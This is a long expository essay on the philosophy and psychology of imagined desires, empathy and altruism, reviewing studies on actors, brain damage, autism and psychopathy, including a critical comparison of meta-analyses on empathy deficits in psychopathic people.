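Doggett and Egan's version suggests how someone can imagine a desire without acting on it. They hold that imagined desires dispose people to do whatever would make the desired thing true in the game. Barking makes it true in the game that a dog barked. But a theatregoer who shouted a warning would not make it true in the play that anyone had warned Othello, and a detective at her desk isn't playing a game.

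This does not cover everything, because stabbing the actress with a real knife would make it true in the play that Iago stabbed Emilia, and so would using a blunt one. Adam still has to choose between them out of ordinary concern for his colleague. Nichols and Stich make a similar point about children who make mud pies. If an imagined desire to eat pie worked like a real one, the children would eat the mud. Nichols and Stich also ask what imagined desire could explain somebody pretending to be a dead cat, since dead cats do not want anything. Their own explanation, that the person wants to behave like a dead cat, is much simpler here.

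### What is Adam's and what is Iago's

None of these philosophers thinks that Adam believes Joseph has wronged him. They disagree about where Iago's wish for revenge goes.

| Account | Adam's beliefs | Adam's desires | What he holds as Iago's | Adam's feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichols and Stich | He is on stage, and Iago would now take the handkerchief | To act much as Iago would, without hurting anyone | A description of a world in which he is Iago and wants revenge | Real anger, if his emotions respond to the description |
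| Currie; Doggett and Egan | He is on stage | To perform well, without hurting anyone | An imagined belief that Othello wronged him and an imagined desire for revenge | Anger produced by the imagined belief and imagined desire together |
| Kind | He is on stage, and Iago would now take the handkerchief | To act much as Iago would, and perhaps also that the fictional Othello should fall | Only the imagined belief that Othello wronged him | Anger produced by the imagined belief and a real desire |
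| Langland-Hassan | He is on stage, and in the play Othello passed Iago over | To act much as Iago would, and perhaps that Othello should fall in the play | Nothing in a separate store, only beliefs about the play and about Iago | Anger produced by ordinary beliefs and desires about the play |

The feelings are the hardest to assign to the character, because the imaginer's own heart speeds up. Nichols and Stich describe an experiment by the psychologist David Buss in which men's heart rates rose markedly when they imagined their partner having sex with someone else, much as Iago does. Currie and Ravenscroft propose imagined desires but not imagined emotions to go with them.

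Van Leeuwen, in *The Imaginative Agent*, explains such reactions without appealing to desire. Mental imagery uses many of the same brain areas as perception, and perception can set off an emotion before a person forms a belief about what he sees. People may flinch at a rubber snake that they know is a toy. If Van Leeuwen is right, Adam could picture Othello with Emilia and feel a jolt of anger without having any desire, real or imagined. His anger would therefore not be evidence that he had taken on Iago's aim.

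### Actors who lose themselves

Adam might become so absorbed that he stops noticing he is acting. Jim Carrey played the comedian Andy Kaufman in the film *Man on the Moon*. According to Kaufman's friend Bob Zmuda, Carrey was himself on only two of the 85 days of filming, and on the others he was either Kaufman or Tony Clifton, one of Kaufman's alter egos. Zmuda said Carrey then had trouble shaking off Clifton and would wake up as him.

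In *The Imagination Box*, Liao and Doggett (2014) use this case to answer Susanna Schellenberg, who had argued that belief and imagination lie on a continuum. On her view, a deeply immersed actor is somewhere in between, so Carrey would have partly believed he was Kaufman. Quarantining would then weaken just when the actor was most absorbed.

Liao and Doggett reply that Carrey kept track of the camera, although Kaufman, whom he was playing, was not making a film. Daniel Day-Lewis, playing a paralysed man in *My Left Foot*, demanded help to move around the set but not to use the bathroom. They also cite a study in which an adult at a pretend picnic really bit into a Playdough cookie, which shocked the three- and four-year-olds playing with her. If the children had half-believed it was a cookie, her bite should have seemed more normal.

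Liao and Doggett suggest that immersion depends on attention. Carrey may have still known he was pretending but stopped thinking about it. They do not defend this idea at length, but it explains how he could lose his self-consciousness and still direct his performance well. It also makes Velleman's complaint less worrying, since a desire to imitate somebody can guide a performer who is not thinking about that desire.

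Carrey's behavior around the camera is good evidence of what he believed, but weak evidence of what he wanted. He might have had an unnoticed desire to act like Kaufman, as Nichols and Stich would expect, or he might have wanted in imagination what Kaufman wanted. Either way, he would have played Kaufman convincingly and stayed in the shot. The mornings as Clifton are harder for both accounts to explain, because nobody was filming. Nichols and Stich's account requires that Carrey still wanted to act like Clifton, while Doggett and Egan's requires that his imagined desires continued without a game. Both are possible, but a friend's story isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

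Liao and Doggett also see a general problem for anyone who, like Nichols and Stich, accepts a separate imagination but rejects imagined desires. If imagining is a separate kind of mental state because it works differently from believing, then wanting Desdemona to live seems to be one too, because it works differently from ordinary wanting. Doggett had already argued for imagined desires, but he and Liao acknowledge that reasons for doing without them may also be reasons for doing without a separate imagination. Langland-Hassan is willing to do without both.

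### Wanting something halfway

Kind has two further objections to imagined desires. The first is that people can usually tell whether they believe something or are only imagining it, but have no comparable way of telling a desire from an imagined one. The second is that people hold themselves responsible for what they want in fiction. Kind was bothered to find that she had wanted a murderer to escape the police in the film *Match Point*. She argues that this reaction makes most sense if her desire was real.

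In *Longings in Limbo*, Roelofs (2021) replies that many such states are neither definitely real desires nor definitely imagined ones. Evidence limits what people believe, and what is in front of them limits what they see. Imagination lifts those limits, so imagining a tiger is easy to tell apart from seeing one. Desires have looser limits to begin with, so imagining a desire differs less from having one. Roelofs concludes that this is why people sometimes judge each other for these desires and sometimes don't.

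This would make imagined aims harder to keep separate from one's own than imagined beliefs. Half-believing something is usually a fault in a person's reasoning, which gives her a reason to make up her mind, but Roelofs sees nothing irrational in half-wanting something. Suppose Adam notices during the run that he enjoys Iago's contempt for Cassio. There may be no fact yet about whether he shares it, and he has no particular need to find out. If he starts spreading rumours about the actor who plays Cassio, he has come to share the contempt.

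## How another's distress becomes a reason to help

Someone else's distress can lead a person to act even when she shares none of his aims. Suppose Leila sees a stranger, Tom, crying on a bench. Tom wants a drink. If Leila comes to care about him, she will want him to get home safely, and she may try to talk him out of the drink. Her concern gives her a new aim for Tom that he doesn't hold himself.

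Leila's response to Tom can be described in five steps. She notices that he is upset, feels some of his distress herself, and recognises that the distress is his. She then becomes concerned for him, uncomfortable on her own account, or both. Finally, one of these feelings gives her a motive to act.

### Where the sequence can break off

Leila may miss the tears because she is looking at her phone, or she may see them without knowing what they mean. The autism specialist Peter Vermeulen describes a 12-year-old autistic girl who told a staff member that a crying classmate was making a "funny noise".

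People also choose what to attend to. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, had participants choose between two decks of cards 40 times. Both decks led to photographs of child refugees, but participants were told to focus on the child's feelings if they chose one deck and on the child's appearance if they chose the other. The 16 participants without brain damage chose feelings 37% of the time. In a second version, they chose to think about another person's reaction to a picture, instead of their own, only 31% of the time. In a companion study, *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage*, 24 healthy participants made these choices 52% and 40% of the time. Neither group clearly avoided the refugees' feelings, but both chose to report their own reactions more often than to work out someone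 else's.

If Leila does look at Tom, she may catch some of his distress. Watching somebody in pain activates some of the same brain areas as being in pain, chiefly the anterior insula, deep in the side of the brain, and part of the cingulate cortex, near the midline. In *Shared and distinct functional networks for empathy and pain processing*, Fallon, Roberts and Stancak (2020) pooled 39 imaging studies of people watching pain to compare watching pain with being in pain. The overlap does not prove that the watcher shares the feeling, since one brain area can have several functions. Leila may also know that Tom is miserable without feeling anything herself.

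Babies catch distress from others before they can tell it apart from their own, as Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry note in *Two systems for empathy*. An adult who never learned to make this distinction could catch Tom's distress and feel low, but she might blame something she ate and would have no reason to think about Tom.

Once Leila knows that the distress is Tom's, her attention can turn to him or to herself. If her own discomfort takes over, she can end it by crossing the road. If she is concerned about Tom, crossing the road won't satisfy her, because it doesn't help him. Even then she may not help, because her train leaves in four minutes or because she assumes a nurse will come out.

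### Imagining Tom, and imagining being Tom

Batson, Early and Salvarani (1997), in *Perspective Taking*, studied what leads people to feel concern or distress. They played students a made-up radio interview with a young woman in serious need. A third of the students tried to stay objective, a third imagined how the woman felt, and a third imagined how they would feel in her situation. Students who imagined her feelings felt concern, while those who imagined themselves in her place felt both concern and distress. The distress makes sense, because people who picture the disaster happening to them have a problem of their own to deal with.

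The instructions affect concern less than this suggests. A later analysis pooled 85 papers that used them. People who imagined the other person's feelings reported only slightly more concern than people who imagined themselves in that person's place (g = 0.12) or people who received no instructions (g = 0.08, which could be due to chance). But people who tried to stay objective reported clearly less concern than people who received no instructions (g = 0.45). Concern for one person in trouble therefore seems to come without much effort, at least among the students who made up most of the samples. The studies mainly showed that people can hold it back. Since the analysis covered only concern, it doesn't show how reliably imagining oneself in trouble adds distress.

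Imagining oneself in another's place does not always make people fairer, either. In *As you would have them do unto you*, Batson, Lishner and colleagues let participants assign themselves and another person to two tasks, one clearly more desirable. Imagining themselves in the other person's place had little effect on their choices. It had more effect in a second experiment, where participants would get a large reward and the other person nothing unless the participants switched to a moderate reward for both. Somebody had to do the worse task in the first experiment, so perhaps the exercise works better when there is a fair option that leaves nobody badly off.

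### Helping when it is easy to leave

People who feel concern for someone may still help for their own sake. The French writer La Rochefoucauld thought that even the most disinterested love was a bargain people made in the hope of gaining something for themselves. Batson's *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) contrasts this view with his empathy-altruism hypothesis, which holds that empathic concern makes people want to benefit the other person as an end in itself.

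He tested it by varying how easily people could leave. Someone who helps to relieve her own discomfort should stop helping when going home is an easier way to relieve it, while someone who wants the other person to be better off should help either way.

In a 1981 experiment by Batson and others, 44 women watched a student called Elaine apparently receive electric shocks, and could then take her place. If they refused, some would have to watch all ten rounds of shocks, while others could leave after two. To vary concern, the experimenters led half of the women to think that Elaine's values and interests were much like their own. Among the women who thought Elaine was different from them, 7 of 11 took her place if they would otherwise have to keep watching, but only 2 of 11 did if they could leave. Among those who thought she was similar, the figures were 9 of 11 and 10 of 11 respectively.

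Similarity produces concern indirectly, so in a 1983 experiment Batson and colleagues compared people by the feelings they reported. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a similar result, in which people who mainly felt concern still helped when they could easily leave. People who mainly felt distress helped chiefly when they would otherwise have to keep watching, and were then even more willing to help than those who felt concern. Personal distress can be a strong motive when a person cannot leave, as it may be for a parent alone with a screaming baby.

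Leaving the room may not be enough to escape, however. A concerned participant might help so that she doesn't keep thinking about Elaine at home. Two later experiments varied how easily participants could expect to stop thinking about the person in need, and the results again favoured altruism.

Other critics argue that whatever raises concern for someone, such as kinship or similarity, also makes people feel that they and the other person are partly one. Helping Elaine would then be partly helping oneself. This is harder to test because concern and the feeling of oneness tend to rise together. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, argue only that altruism is one of several motives for helping. The experiments support that claim fairly well, since they rule out the simplest selfish explanation, that people help just to escape an unpleasant sight.

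### Damage to two parts of the brain

If people had to share a feeling before they could understand it, an injury that stopped them sharing feelings would also stop them understanding other people. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues looked for patients who had lost one ability but kept the other. They compared 11 people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, with eight who had damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobes. They also tested 11 people with damage farther back in the brain and 34 healthy people.

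One test used stories in which somebody moves an object, unaware that its owner is peeking. Participants had to say what the mover thought the owner knew. The ventromedial patients did worse than the other groups, and also reported being less inclined to take other people's perspectives. The inferior frontal patients managed this test but were worse than healthy people at naming emotions from photographs of eyes. They also scored lower on what the researchers called emotional empathy. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues concluded that there are two systems, either of which can fail while the other still works.

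Their measures do not quite support that conclusion. The emotional empathy score averages Davis's scales for empathic concern and personal distress, neither of which measures whether people share others' feelings. Concern alone did not differ significantly between the groups. Naming an emotion in a photograph is affective theory of mind, a kind of understanding. The study is therefore evidence that injuries in different places harm different abilities, but it does not isolate the sharing of feelings.

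The published averages are also puzzling. The inferior frontal patients supposedly had low emotional empathy, yet their average for concern is the highest of any group in the table, at 6.32 on a scale from −14 to 14, compared with 6.00 for the healthy participants. Their average for distress is also slightly higher than the healthy participants'. The patients with damage farther back have by far the lowest distress. Swapping these two patient groups' figures for concern and distress would make the table agree with the text, so this may just be a printing error.

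The main groups had only eight and 11 patients, so one or two unusual people could change the result. Most of the patients had head injuries, and the researchers could not completely rule out more widespread damage. Later work has not settled which parts of the brain shared feeling depends on. *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors* describes a study of 27 people with right-sided strokes that linked the loss of affective empathy to the anterior insula and the temporal pole, at the front of the temporal lobe. According to *Empathy in Adults with Acquired Brain Injury*, adults with moderate or severe head injuries usually report less affective empathy than healthy people, but several studies have found no difference.

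Ventromedial damage may also affect more than understanding. Scheffer and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants overheard someone talk about a personal tragedy before dividing money with a partner. Patients with ventromedial damage did not give more to a partner they believed was suffering, although other participants did. The patients may have understood less, cared less or found it harder to turn their concern into a decision.

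Scheffer and colleagues tested whether such patients avoid empathising. In the card task, 13 patients chose to focus on the refugees' feelings 47% of the time, compared with 44% for people with other brain damage and 37% for healthy people. The patients seemed as willing as the others to try to empathise, at least in a laboratory, though a moderate difference could go undetected in such a small group.

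### Two networks that partly overlap

With brain imaging, researchers can look for the same division in many more people. Schurz, Radua and colleagues (2020), in *Toward a Hierarchical Model of Social Cognition*, pooled 188 studies with 4,207 participants. They sorted the studies into 11 kinds of task, made an average map of brain activity for each kind, and grouped similar maps.

One group of maps came from tasks such as stories about false beliefs and games in which players guess an opponent's intentions. These tasks mostly engage the default mode network, which includes the medial prefrontal cortex and the region where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. A second group came from watching or sharing another person's pain or emotion, which engages the insula and areas involved in movement and touch. A third group combined features of both and included maps from tasks such as judging what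 someone feels from her situation.

The Eyes test fell into the same group as watching pain, although people taking it judge what somebody thinks or feels. This suggests that the brain does not neatly separate understanding from feeling. The division may depend more on whether a person is responding to a face or body in front of her or working out something she cannot see. Leila would rely more on the first process if she saw Tom crying, and more on the second if she read his medical file.

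The two networks also work together to some extent. *A Quantitative Review of Brain Activation Maps* (Kranewitter and Schurz, 2025) reanalysed the data and compared them with studies of people playing games with each other. About half of the area active during those games also appeared in at least one of the three groups of maps. Most of the overlap was with the false-belief group, but some was with the areas active when people watch pain.

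Zaki (2011) points out that researchers have mostly used different kinds of experiment to study how people share feelings and how they attribute mental states, so some of the apparent division could come from the materials. *Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* partly addresses this problem, because its participants watched emotional or neutral videos and then answered questions about those same videos. Activity in the empathy network was still largely uncorrelated with activity in the theory-of-mind network, so people whose brains responded strongly to the emotional videos did not reliably show a strong response when they had to work out what the speaker thought.

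### Caring about people who are hard to read

Empathy researchers often cite autistic people as an example of people who care about others without easily understanding them. In 1985, the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave 20 autistic children a false-belief story much like the one about Maxi's chocolate. Sixteen wrongly pointed to where the object really was, while most of the other children, including most of those with Down's syndrome, answered correctly. The review *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population* describes autism as a deficit in cognitive but not affective empathy.

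Clinicians give many examples of autistic people showing concern for others. Frith describes an autistic person who read about a community suffering from hunger and felt for them, having been hungry himself. The psychiatrist Digby Tantam observes that autistic people can become visibly upset by accounts of mistreated people or animals. These are clinical observations, not experiments, and they do not show how common such concern is, but they show that someone who has difficulty reading people can still care about them. If Leila were autistic, she might need Tom to tell her that his brother had just died, but she might then stay with him until his family arrived.

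Researchers dispute how much of the difficulty comes from autism itself. Some autistic people also have alexithymia, which is trouble identifying one's own emotions. In a 2010 imaging study by Geoffrey Bird and others, people with more alexithymia showed a weaker response in the insula when someone close to them was in pain, whether or not they were autistic. Once the researchers accounted for alexithymia, autism made no difference to this response. This fits the finding by Sunahara and colleagues that people who understand their own emotions better also do better on tests of reading others.

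The sociologist Damian Milton argues that the difficulty is mutual, which he calls the double empathy problem. Non-autistic people misread autistic people too, but psychologists have written most of the tests from a non-autistic point of view. In a Japanese study from 2014, 15 autistic people seemed to empathise more with other autistic people than with non-autistic people. The sample was small, but the result fits Milton's idea better than a general inability to empathise.

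Another proposal is that some autistic people feel others' emotions too strongly while finding the source of those emotions hard to interpret. Someone overwhelmed by her own distress may cover her ears and leave the room. An observer could easily mistake this for coldness, even though, on the five-step account, she reached the step of sharing the other person's distress.

### Understanding a rival

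Considering others' perspectives can also make people less generous. In *When Perspective Taking Increases Taking* (2006), Nicholas Epley, Eugene Caruso and Max Bazerman studied groups whose members had to divide a limited resource. People tend to think they deserve more than an equal share. Compared with members who did not consider the others' perspectives, those who did said that a smaller share would be fair for them, but then took more.

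If three villages fish the same shrinking lake, a villager who thinks about the other two may realise that they also have families to feed, and lower her idea of a fair catch for herself. But she may also suspect that they will overfish, and so go out early and take more than she otherwise would have. Epley and colleagues call this reactive egoism, and found that it weakened when people were cooperating instead of competing. Thinking about her neighbours' aims changes what the villager does, but she works against those aims instead of adopting them.

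The experiments tested the effect of considering other people's perspectives, not of understanding them accurately, and the neighbours may have had no plan to overfish. This kind of selfish behaviour requires no special skill at reading people. In the questionnaires that Shukla and Upadhyay pooled, people who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a cynical and exploitative approach to others, reported very slightly less cognitive empathy (r = −.09) and less affective empathy (r = −.29).

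### Empathy and aggression

People with little empathy are only slightly more aggressive than others, which suggests that shared feeling or concern is not the main thing that stops people from hurting each other. In *The (Non)Relation Between Empathy and Aggression*, David Vachon, Donald Lynam and Jarrod Johnson (2014) pooled 106 results from students, offenders and other adults. The correlation was −.11, so differences in empathy accounted for about 1% of the variation in aggression. With a correlation of that size, about 53 or 54% of the less empathic half of a population would fall in the more aggressive half, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. The correlation was strongest for verbal aggression, at −.20, compared with −.12 for physical and −.09 for sexual aggression.

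Most of these studies measured empathy with questionnaires, which may miss important differences between people. For example, someone who feels nothing when another person is hurt and someone who enjoys it both score low on many questionnaires. Vachon and Lynam later designed one that asks about enjoying other people's pain. Correcting for random error in the scores would not make the correlation large. If both measures had a reliability of .75, it would change from −.11 to about −.15.

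There are also good reasons to expect only a weak link between lack of concern and violence. Leila could feel nothing for Tom and go home, because indifference gives her no motive to hurt him. People who attack somebody may be drunk, frightened or furious, and some feel plenty of concern for other people at other times. A father who hits a man for frightening his daughter may be acting partly out of concern for her.

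Concern does not always seem to require shared feeling. If Leila sees a toddler walking happily towards a busy road, she will be alarmed for him, though he has no distress for her to share. She can also care about a patient under anaesthetic. In both cases, she only needs to understand that something bad may happen to someone and to want it not to happen. Still, shared distress probably makes concern more likely when the other person is visibly suffering.

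Sharing others' distress could still be necessary earlier in life. A child who never shared anyone else's distress might learn to recognise it accurately without ever coming to care about it. Studies of adults who lost the ability to share feelings through an injury cannot rule this out, because those adults may have learned to care long before the injury. A better test would be to study people who have shared little of others' distress since childhood.

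## What psychopathy shows about understanding without concern

People with strong psychopathic traits come closest to being a group that understands others without concern for them. The traits are callousness, manipulation, shallow emotion and impulsive antisocial conduct, and people have them to different degrees. Suppose Carl, who has all four to a high degree, befriends an elderly widow, Mrs Hale. He works out that she is lonely, that letters from her bank frighten her, and that she would love somebody else to open them. He offers to do it, and over the next year he empties her account. On the familiar view of psychopathy, Carl understands Mrs Hale as well as anyone else would, but her fear doesn't trouble him.

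This view goes back to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley, who in 1941 described people whose outward good adjustment was a "mask of sanity". *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021) quotes his remark that such a man, however well people treat him, shows no consistent appreciation "except superficial and transparent protestations", and offers those mostly when he expects to gain by them. Somebody who does this must have some idea of what other people want to hear. But "transparent" implies that other people see through the protestations, so Cleckley was not obviously describing someone expert at reading other people.

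The neuroscientist James Blair proposed that psychopathic people can infer what others think but don't feel others' distress, and so never learn to connect hurting people with something unpleasant. A child who snatches a toy usually dislikes the crying that follows, which helps teach him not to snatch. If the crying doesn't bother him, he learns only that snatching gets him toys. In 1996, Blair and others tested how well 25 psychopathic offenders and 25 other offenders understood characters' mental states in stories, and found no deficit in the psychopathic group.

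Comparisons with autistic people seemed to support Blair. In *Feeling, caring, knowing*, boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about a victim's feelings than autistic boys or comparison boys did, especially if they had hurt him deliberately to get something. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* describes a study of 110 adults by Lockwood and others. Those with more psychopathic traits shared other people's emotions less but were no worse at taking their perspective, while those with more autistic traits showed the opposite pattern. The two studies support different parts of the familiar view, because the boys' answers concern caring and the adults' results concern shared feeling. The adults were young volunteers from the community and university databases, and probably few of them were much like Carl.

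### The Psychopathy Checklist

Most research on psychopathy in prisons uses psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). A trained clinician interviews the prisoner, reads his file and scores him 0, 1 or 2 on each of 20 items, so totals run from 0 to 40. Clinicians in the United States diagnose psychopathy at scores of 30 or more, but some researchers use a cutoff of 25. Chang and colleagues estimate that 15–25% of prisoners and 1% of the general population qualify for the diagnosis.

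The items fall into four groups. The interpersonal items cover charm, lying and manipulation, and the affective items cover shallow emotion and a lack of remorse or empathy. Researchers often combine these two groups as Factor 1. Factor 2 combines the lifestyle items, such as impulsivity and irresponsibility, with the antisocial items, such as criminal behaviour and poor self-control.

Two people can each reach 30 with full marks on 15 items and zero on the other five, yet have only ten of their high-scoring items in common. One of them could score zero on the item for lack of empathy. Jennifer Skeem and David Cooke have argued that criminal behaviour should not count towards the score, because it may result from a callous personality but is not itself a personality trait. If only some of the traits go with poor empathy, a total score will partly hide the link between those traits and empathy.

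The clinician also rates lack of empathy, which matters when courts treat a high psychopathy score as evidence of it. Larsen, McLaren and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychopathic Persons Lack Empathy?*, note that a finding that someone lacks empathy can justify a harsher sentence, though clinicians find the trait hard to score reliably. They argue that if prisoners with high scores do as well as others on empathy tests, clinicians may be misjudging them. The tests could also be missing something, since a man may correctly name the emotion in a photograph of a frightened face and still ignore his wife when she is frightened.

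Outside prisons, researchers mostly use questionnaires such as the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale. Chang and colleagues consider these valid for research and say their results agree well with those of the PCL-R, although there is evidence that psychopathic people try to control the impression they make.

### Four reviews with different verdicts

In 2022, Campos and others published a meta-analysis of empathy in psychopathy and in antisocial groups. Burghart and Mier's meta-analysis, published the same year, used only self-report questionnaires. *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) pooled results from tasks with right and wrong answers. Larsen and colleagues reviewed only studies of people whom clinicians had assessed with one of Hare's checklists, and counted significant results without averaging them.

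| Review | People | Measures of empathy | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campos and others | People with psychopathy, and antisocial groups | Cognitive and affective empathy | In psychopathy, g = −0.40 for affective and −0.22 for cognitive empathy; the opposite pattern in antisocial groups |
| Burghart and Mier | Prison, clinical and community samples | Davis's questionnaire and one on alexithymia | People with more psychopathic traits reported less empathy, by an amount that depended on the trait |
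| Song and colleagues | 7,463 adults and children in 42 studies, inside and outside institutions | Theory-of-mind tasks | r = −.126 |
| Larsen and colleagues | 5,711 people in 66 studies, assessed with Hare's checklists | Questionnaires, tasks and tests of recognising emotions | 1,490 of 1,672 results (89%) were not significant |

Campos and Song report nearly the same deficit in cognitive empathy, since one gives a g of −0.22, equivalent to a correlation of about −.11, and the other gives a correlation of −.126. At −.126, about 54% of the more psychopathic half of a population would score in the lower half on theory-of-mind tasks, compared with 50% if psychopathy and scores were unrelated. Song and colleagues report larger deficits in other conditions, with correlations of about .5 for schizophrenia, .28 for depression and .21 for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

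The gap in affective empathy is larger, but not dramatic. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.40 means that about 66% of the comparison group would score above the average psychopathic person, compared with 59% for cognitive empathy. Psychopathic people therefore seem to differ more in feeling than in understanding, but the familiar view exaggerates this contrast. Many of them report or show as much shared feeling as other people do, and their understanding is slightly worse than average. Some of the difference could also come from the measures, because researchers often measure affective empathy through self-report.

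### Why most results can be null when a deficit exists

Larsen and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that people with high checklist scores lack empathy. Their 89% figure comes from counting significant results, which is a poor guide to the size of an effect. Suppose twenty small studies each find a correlation of −.12. Each might be nonsignificant alone, so a reviewer who counted them would record twenty nulls. Taken together, though, twenty negative correlations are good evidence of a small effect.

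Small studies are common in this field. Song and colleagues calculated that the median study in their review had about a 22% chance of detecting a correlation of −.126, and that an 80% chance would require about 388 people. The studies that Larsen and colleagues reviewed averaged 87 people, and by the usual calculation, a study of that size would miss such a correlation about four times in five. Blair's comparison of 25 offenders with 25 others would have missed it about six times in seven, so his result doesn't show that psychopathic offenders understand others as well as other people do.

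Larsen and colleagues found that 11% of results were significant. If no deficit existed and researchers reported every test, about 5% would be significant by chance. If the true correlation were −.126 in every test and each study were of average size, about 21% would be significant. The 11% figure might mean that some measures detect a small deficit and others do not, or that there is no deficit and researchers ran several analyses and favoured those that gave significant results.

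Larsen and colleagues prefer the second explanation. Their best argument is that studies with high statistical power produced a larger share of null results (89.3%) than studies with low power (81.5%). If the deficit were real, the more powerful studies should have found it more often. The argument is weaker if "high power" meant enough power to detect a medium-sized effect, because such a study could easily miss a small one.

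They also had reason not to average the results, because about half of the data they needed would have been missing or estimated. More than a third of the studies gave incomplete statistics, and researchers had left out more than a fifth of all test results. If the missing results were mostly null, an average of the rest would exaggerate the deficit. Song and colleagues looked for signs of publication bias and found little, and a standard correction strengthened their correlation to −.164. But that correction relies on a lopsided spread of published results, so it may not detect null results that researchers left out of a published paper.

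The two reviews also differ less about prisoners than their main findings suggest. In prisons, forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, Song and colleagues found a correlation of −.107, with a 95% confidence interval from −.237 to .023, so the true correlation could be zero. In the community it was −.170, with an interval that excluded zero. The evidence for a deficit is therefore weaker in the population that Larsen and colleagues studied, but the difference between the two settings was not significant, so the results do not show that prisoners are less affected than other people.

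For this comparison, Song and colleagues excluded nine studies that had mixed prisoners or forensic patients with people from the community. Those studies are hard to interpret because a psychopathic prisoner and a community volunteer may differ in schooling, drug use and time spent in prison, any of which could affect a test score.

Age differences can also distort results. In *The Influence of Psychopathy on Incarcerated Inmates' Cognitive Empathy*, Flórez, Ferrer and colleagues (2022) gave the Eyes test to 204 Spanish prisoners, all rated on the PCL-R by the same researcher. Prisoners with higher scores on the lifestyle items at first seemed slightly better at the test. But older prisoners did worse (r = −.26), and the link with lifestyle disappeared once the researchers adjusted for age. An earlier prison study found that antisocial traits were associated with lower scores, but it did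 not adjust for age, although its participants were between 19 and 71.

Flórez and colleagues conclude that psychopathy neither improves nor worsens cognitive empathy. But even with 204 people, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about .14 in either direction, so their study cannot rule out the small deficit that Song and colleagues found. It is still evidence against the idea that psychopathic prisoners are unusually good at reading people.

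This evidence gives a court little reason to infer from a man's PCL-R score that he cannot understand others. Even if the deficit is real, it is so small that his score barely helps predict how he would do on a test of this ability.

### Which traits go with which deficit

Total scores may hide larger differences between traits. In *Researchers map specific empathy blind spots found in psychopathic personalities*, Petrova (2026) reports on a study by Stephanie Goodhew and Mark Edwards, "On the relationship between psychopathic traits and cognitive empathy, affective empathy, and empathic concern". Goodhew and Edwards gave questionnaires to 300 students and other adults, with an average age of about 20. They measured egocentricity, callousness and antisociality separately, then examined how each was related to each kind of empathy after controlling for the other kinds.

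More egocentric people reported less empathic concern, but said they understood and shared others' feelings about as much as anyone else did. More callous people reported less concern and much less shared feeling. More antisocial people differed from others only in cognitive empathy. For example, an egocentric colleague might notice that you are tired, feel a little flat himself and still leave you to finish the report, while a callous colleague would do the same without feeling flat.

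Empathy scores accounted for 58% of the variation in callousness but only 8% of the variation in antisociality. The first figure is high partly because the questionnaires overlap. People report whether they are indifferent to others' feelings on the callousness questionnaire and whether they are moved by them on the empathy questionnaire, so consistent answers alone will produce a strong link. The link between antisociality and cognitive empathy is more informative because the questions overlap less, and it fits the pattern that Campos and others found in antisocial groups.

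It doesn't fit the results from tasks as well. Song and colleagues found that interpersonal and affective traits correlated slightly more strongly with poor performance (r = −.130) than lifestyle and antisocial traits did (r = −.112). The difference was statistically significant but too small to matter much in practice. People who act on impulse may be right when they say they rarely consider someone else's point of view, but may still manage it when a researcher asks them to. Questionnaires would then measure their habit and tasks their ability.

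Results also depend on who fills in the questionnaire. Chang and colleagues report that young people with callous traits describe their own cognitive empathy as normal or only slightly low, while their parents and teachers rate it much lower. The young people may lack insight into themselves. Or a teacher who thinks a boy is cold may give him a low rating for understanding too, even if he understands his classmates well but doesn't care about them.

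Song and colleagues note that Burghart and Mier found a weaker link between psychopathic traits and low empathic concern among prisoners and patients than among people in the community. Prisoners may have more to gain by appearing caring, especially if they think a parole board could see their answers.

### Beliefs, emotions and hard questions

A more careful version of the familiar view is that psychopathic people are good at working out what others believe but worse at working out what they feel. Chang and colleagues favour something like this, since the studies they reviewed found no deficit in judging thoughts and beliefs but gave mixed results for emotions. Song and colleagues found no such difference: psychopathy correlated at −.146 with performance on tasks about thoughts and beliefs, and at −.118 on tasks about emotions. Many of the individual studies that found no problem with beliefs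 were probably too small to detect one.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the mixed results for emotions depend on how complicated the task is. Sharp and Vanwoerden showed adolescents a 15-minute film about a dinner party, and those with more callous traits were worse at saying what the characters felt. In a cartoon experiment by Shamay-Tsoory and others, psychopathic adults could tell which object a character loved, but had difficulty telling whether he loved the same object as another character. Simple cartoons and single judgements usually showed no difference. Chang and colleagues think that psychopathic people may compensate for their difficulty when a judgement is easy but run out of mental resources when it is hard.

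Another possible explanation is that easy tests cannot reveal a small deficit, whatever its cause, if nearly everyone gets the questions right. In addition, the film's characters are white and middle-class, and viewers from other backgrounds may have more trouble following them.

Recognising basic emotions from faces is a simpler skill still, and Song and colleagues left it out. A 2012 meta-analysis by Dawel and others found that people with more psychopathic traits were worse at it, and not only for fear and sadness. Blair's theory predicts trouble mainly with signs of distress, so a general weakness fits it less well. Larsen and colleagues included emotion recognition in their count and still found mostly null results.

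People who are violent and impulsive but not especially callous seem to have a different difficulty. Chang and colleagues describe a study by Dolan and Fullam of men with antisocial personality disorder, which is diagnosed mainly from repeated rule-breaking, aggression and irresponsibility. The men could tell when somebody in a story had committed a faux pas, but they were worse at saying how the characters felt afterwards. They may have had general trouble with reasoning or attention.

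### What a successful fraud proves

Song and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people may often work from assumptions about what others think, or use fairly crude flattery. This may weaken the intuitive case for psychopathic mindreading, which rests largely on people like Carl, who seems to have needed to understand Mrs Hale in order to fool her. Carl may tell every widow he meets that she must be lonely, and he needs only one for whom it is true. Others turn him away, but nobody records those failures as evidence that he is bad at reading people.

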